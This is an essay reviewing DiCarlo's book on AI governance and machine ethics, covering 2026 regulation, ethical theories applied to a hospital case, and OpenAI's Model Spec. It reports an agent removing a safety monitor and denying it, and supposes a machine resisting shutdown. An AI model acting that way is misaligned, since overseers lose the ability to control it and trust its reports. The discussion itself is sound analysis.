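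The right to know is the easier part to put into practice. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argue that the public cannot see who might be responsible for the benefits and risks of AI, and propose a registry as the first step. DiCarlo also asks readers to press companies for openness and lobby their governments. He told his Santa Barbara audience to boycott social media platforms they dislike and to vote strategically.

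A right to vote on the risk is harder to deliver. Canadians can vote for a government that regulates AI in Canada, but most of the leading companies are American, and Canadians can't vote in the United States. This is a good reason for an international body, but such a body would be further from voters than a parliament is, and some of its member governments would be unelected. Voters might also decide that the medical benefits are worth the risk. DiCarlo's democratic argument supports their right to make that choice, even if he would regret it.

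### Protecting the leaders and helping the rivals

Some critics fear that regulation would mainly protect the largest companies. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* argues that heavy-handed rules stifle innovation while politically connected firms gain power. A large company can afford lawyers and safety auditors more easily than a company with twenty employees can.

The best reply is to exempt small companies. Registration would be a minor expense for a firm that can buy tens of thousands of chips. But the exemption would not address the danger that big companies will write the rules to suit themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. DiCarlo's independent body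 is meant to avoid this problem, though it would need inspectors who understand the most advanced systems and have not come from the companies that build them.

Others fear that regulation would let a rival, usually China, take the lead. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers share this worry, and that the gap is closing. DiCarlo can reply that his accord is meant to bind China too, and he says that the West has to work with China. Until China agrees, a country that is six months ahead, for example, could spend three months on testing and still finish first. This wouldn't work if the countries were level, or if the rival stole the leader's model. Registration avoids the problem almost entirely, because it takes hardly any time.

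A treaty would also require some trust between countries, or a way to manage without it. On a Center for Humane Technology podcast, the policy researcher Janet Egan said that AI's risks would cross borders wherever they began, but that countries trust one another less now than in the 1990s, when they were building global institutions. DiCarlo drafted his accord in that decade.

### The proposal and the events of 2026

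DiCarlo predicted in 2024 that a Trump government would "open up the floodgates on AI" to stay ahead of China. Since then, governments and companies have adopted or proposed something like each part of his accord, though mostly within one country. There is no evidence that he influenced them. The accord's central idea was already common, and OpenAI's leaders had called for "something like an IAEA" in 2023.

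Several American states have introduced registration and transparency requirements. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Singer and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California applies the law will affect AI governance worldwide. New York has opened a register of large developers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

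The lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws do not think these laws are enough. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the companies to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing development. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

The European Union comes closest to an international regulator that can punish companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can keep an American company's product out of the EU's 27 countries, but it cannot stop the company from training a dangerous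 model in the United States.

In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reports that six companies signed a White House accord, voluntarily committing to internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord includes some of the accountability DiCarlo proposes but not the power to punish, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering binding rules.

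Amodei's November plan goes further. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Governments could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give the United States most of the domestic oversight DiCarlo proposes. Altman and Elon Musk had welcomed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own interests. The charge is most plausible for the waiting period, since an equal delay for everyone would preserve Anthropic's lead, and weaker for the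 evaluators, who would be watching Anthropic too.

Some of the people building AI also want it to be possible to stop or slow its development. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The employees' July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", was more cautious. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it became necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. By November, Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", while still arguing for a slower pace.

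Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the nearest equivalent to DiCarlo's international agency. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wanted it running by the end of the year. He modeled it on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate their own industry under government supervision. The United States would lead it, which might make it quicker to set up but harder for China to accept.

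China and the United States have at least begun to talk, and in September they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is a small international version of the transparency DiCarlo proposes. When Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump gave no details of the guardrails. The hotline relies on each country to report its own failures, whereas DiCarlo's accord would need inspectors who could find failures that a government wanted to hide.

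## Whose values: the ethical reasoning and the reviewers' verdict

Even a regulator with excellent inspectors would have to decide what a machine may do, and DiCarlo wants it to decide on ethical grounds. According to the notes to Keen On America, he objects that profit and geopolitical competition now shape AI more than ethics does. Under ethics-led governance, the rules would rest on stated moral principles, and a company or an army could not drop them when they became inconvenient.

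DiCarlo told Jacobsen that people need ethics to guide their own conduct as they develop and use AI, and that they also have to decide which principles to put into the machine. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Scrupulous engineers could give a machine bad principles by accident, and a machine that does as its owner wishes could serve a cruel owner. A flaw in a machine's principles also affects every hospital that uses the machine, whereas a hospital director with poor judgement harms the patients of one hospital, and a court can hold her to account.

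### The ABCs of critical thinking

The book's fourth chapter prepares readers to judge these matters for themselves. DiCarlo calls his method the ABCs of critical thinking, for arguments, biases and context. A reader states a view as an argument and checks whether the premises support the conclusion. She also looks for biases, including her own, and considers the circumstances and background information.

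Suppose the head of an AI company says that its new system is safe because it passed every test. This conclusion follows only if the tests would have caught a dangerous system, and Bostrom's paperclip maker would have passed them all as long as it had enough wire. The company is biased because it wants to sell the system. The reader may be biased too, if she uses the company's products every day or has always been afraid of robots. The context includes who designed the tests and how long they had to run them. Considering all this won't tell her whether the system is safe, but it will help her decide what to ask.

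She can apply the same method to DiCarlo. He works for a think tank whose funders want to reduce existential risk, and she should check his 5% as strictly as she checks the company's assurances.

### One medical case and four ethical theories

DiCarlo then asks readers who think a use of AI is right or wrong to base that judgement on an ethical theory. He described several such theories to Jacobsen, and a medical case shows how much they help.

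Suppose a hospital network is training an AI system to predict a fatal heart condition early enough to treat it. The system would save 500 patients a year, but to work it needs the genetic records of 40 people with a rare mutation, who gave blood for their own treatment. Nobody has asked them whether their records can be used for research, and the mutation is so rare that someone could identify them even without their names.

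A utilitarian such as the philosopher Peter Singer wants the greatest good for the greatest number, and saving 500 lives a year seems to outweigh the privacy of 40 people. But a utilitarian also has to count indirect effects. If the story got out, 20,000 patients stayed away from their doctors, and one in 40 of them died as a result, those 500 deaths would cancel a year's benefit. Delay also does harm. If asking for permission held the system back by a month, about 42 people would die whom it could have saved.

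People who put rights and dignity first object that the network would treat the 40 as a means to an end. They hold that no benefit to others can replace consent, so the network has to ask and accept a refusal. This is hard to tell a heart patient's family, but defenders of this view reply that patients have a claim to good care, not to whatever they need from somebody else.

Virtue ethics starts from the character of the person deciding. In Aristotle's golden mean, each virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. A good director would neither take the records in secret nor abandon the project for fear of a complaint. She would probably telephone the 40 people this week. A utilitarian or a defender of rights might well give the same sensible advice. But the two would disagree about what to do if one of the 40 said no, and the director cannot use the golden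 mean to choose between them.

DiCarlo asks whether all ethical systems share a principle, and suggests something like the golden rule, which appears in some form in religions worldwide. But to apply this rule, the director has to decide whose place to imagine herself in. As a heart patient, she would want the network to use the records, but as one of the 40, she might not. If she imagines having an equal chance of being any of the 540, she will probably use the records, as a utilitarian would. If she looks for a policy that all of them could accept, her view will be close to that of the defenders of rights.

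The golden rule therefore leaves the disagreement where it was. It does at least prevent the director from forgetting the 40 altogether.

### Whether a machine would follow the golden rule

DiCarlo also wonders whether people could instil a golden rule in the AI. His reasoning, he told Jacobsen, is that "it wouldn't want to harm itself; therefore, it shouldn't harm others."

This assumes that the machine has interests like ours. A chess program does not mind losing. The paperclip maker would resist being melted down, but only because it would then make fewer paperclips. If melting it down would produce more, it might allow it. It could therefore follow the golden rule consistently and still melt people down.

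The argument also assumes that the machine would reason reciprocally. People have a practical reason to do so, because those they mistreat can retaliate. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whom DiCarlo discusses in a section of his ethics chapter, thought people needed common rules partly because even the weakest can kill the strongest. A superintelligence would have little to fear from humans, so developers would have to make it care about people for their own sake, which is again the alignment problem.

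Giving the machine a wish to avoid being harmed would make DiCarlo's reasoning apply to it, but the machine might then resist being switched off.

A better version leaves out the machine's interests and requires it to treat people as they want to be treated. This works whether or not the machine is conscious. But the machine would have to know what people want, and people want different things.

### Who chooses the values

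DiCarlo is sceptical of proposals to program "human values" into AI. According to *Publishers Weekly*, he asks who decides which values count and what it means to act on them. Even if everyone agreed on a list of values, they could still disagree about how to act on them. Two hospitals could both adopt respect for patients as a value, but one might ask permission before every use of a patient's record while the other only removed the names.

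*Publishers Weekly* accepts these criticisms as sound but complains that DiCarlo offers no better alternative. He has more reason than most critics to offer one, because he insists that people must give the machine some morals. If nobody chooses its values carefully, it will still act on whatever it picked up in training.

The alternative could be a fair procedure for choosing values. People who will never agree about the 40 patients might still agree that the machine's owner should not decide alone, much as voters accept elections they lose. If a world assembly drew 1,000 members by lot, about 350 would come from India and China together, 42 from the United States and five from Canada. If every country had one vote instead, Canada would count for as much as India. Choosing between these arrangements requires a judgement about what is fair, so a procedure can't avoid the question of values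 entirely. The assembly would also need something like a court, because its members might vote for privacy without having thought about rare mutations.

DiCarlo supplies parts of a procedure for choosing a machine's morals. He wants voters to have a say and proposes an international regulator. But the accord he describes covers who is building what and how fast. It does not specify how countries would choose the morals or what would happen if they disagreed.

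In his interview with Jacobsen, DiCarlo discusses using AI systems that are not yet superintelligent to help write the ethical guidelines. He associates the idea with the researcher Eric Drexler and hopes it will work. Such systems might find conflicts that human drafters miss. But they would also reflect the values of the companies that trained them, so somebody would still have to check whose ethics had gone into the draft. The reviewer's objection still holds, although DiCarlo is closer to an answer than the review suggests.

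### OpenAI's Model Spec

For now, companies choose the values themselves. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its GPT models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

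Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the five values in the new version. Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. The others are minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's ability to choose and act for themselves, and caring for the people the model's work affects.

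OpenAI's employees write the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a process in which anyone on staff can propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and people from several departments approve the result. OpenAI also collects public comments and has made many changes in response. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is now asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck. The public therefore has a real opportunity to influence the values, but it has no vote and cannot block a change. OpenAI says it was pleasantly surprised by how often its contributors reach a consensus, though this would presumably be harder if they did not all work for OpenAI.

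OpenAI does not want to choose morals for everybody. Its models follow a chain of command that puts OpenAI's firm limits above the instructions of developers and users. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In its example, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without asking the user for an ethical justification. A utilitarian who counted the smokers' deaths might object, while someone who valued autonomy above all would probably approve, so OpenAI still takes a side between two of DiCarlo's theories when it declines to judge the user.

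The five values can also conflict, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. If the hospital director told GPT to use the 40 records, faithfulness to her intent would favour obeying, but concern for the patients' choices would favour refusing. Mowshowitz notes that the rules no user can override now put more emphasis on not exposing private information or breaking the law. GPT should therefore refuse if the law required consent. If no law addressed consent, much would depend on GPT's judgement.

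Much also depends on the people giving the instructions. Under the Spec, GPT may suggest that a user will regret sending an angry email, but it should not decide for her what she "really" wants. It should also support people who try to correct it or shut it down. DiCarlo's golden rule is quite different, because a machine that behaved well only out of self-interest would have no obvious reason to accept a shutdown.

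Microsoft published its own rulebook in September, according to Constantin. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. He also regrets that OpenAI cut back passages about loving humanity and being curious, which it treated as style guidance. A hospital's choice of supplier could therefore determine, perhaps without its patients ever knowing, whether its AI emphasises rules or virtues.

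DiCarlo's question about what it means to act on a value is just as pressing, because writing a value down does not make a machine act on it. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin reports that a week before the new version came out, the company said one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Truthfulness was already in the Spec. In March, OpenAI acknowledged that good answers in training do not guarantee good behaviour in new situations.

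### How reviewers received the book

*Building a God* seems to have received few professional reviews, and the most prominent was unfavourable. *Publishers Weekly* called the book scattered and said it did not stand out in a crowded field. Its reviewer also disliked the long block quotations on nearly every page, which made the book feel like a collection of other people's thoughts. That is a serious fault in a work of advocacy, because readers need to know what the author himself is asking them to accept.

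The reviewer also found it hyperbolic to claim that controlling AI matters more than fighting climate change, nuclear annihilation or world hunger. Someone who accepts a 5% risk of human extinction from AI could defend that ranking, but it is harder for DiCarlo to defend because he repeatedly insists that nobody knows what will happen.

Tolbert (2025) reviewed the book for *The Journal of Values-Based Leadership*. Two readers also left comments on NetGalley, a site that gives reviewers early copies. One, who said they had a beginner's knowledge of AI, found the book informative and fairly in-depth. The other mostly summarized it.

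DiCarlo did better with interviewers. Joel called him a "clear-eyed voice" and the conversation essential listening. The show notes for Keen On America are less enthusiastic and group him with "other self-styled ethicists". He also appeared on Boston public radio station WBUR in *Ask the ethicist* (2025). In *The Race and the Perils of Superintelligence* (Euchner and DiCarlo, 2025), an interview for research and technology managers, he argued that technologists need ethical training too. These appearances helped him reach the public, which was the purpose of the book, but they are weak evidence of its quality. Hosts choose guests they expect to find interesting, and their show notes also advertise the episode.

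*Publishers Weekly* complained that AI almost disappears from the chapter on ethics and critical thinking, behind explanations of cultural relativism, religion and morality, and what an argument is. The complaint partly reflects a difference in audience. The magazine serves booksellers and librarians, and its reviewer had probably seen many books on AI. DiCarlo is writing for people who may never have studied philosophy and who, he believes, should help decide what happens. If the public is to choose a machine's values, it needs practice in reasoning about values, and the definition of an argument is a reasonable place to start.

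This justifies keeping the chapter elementary but not dropping AI from it. Beginners can learn about Hobbes and machines together. Hobbes's point about the weak and the strong is easier to grasp, and matters more, when the strong party is a superintelligence. The chapter could have used a case like that of the 40 patients to introduce each theory in turn and to show readers where they would have to make up their own minds.
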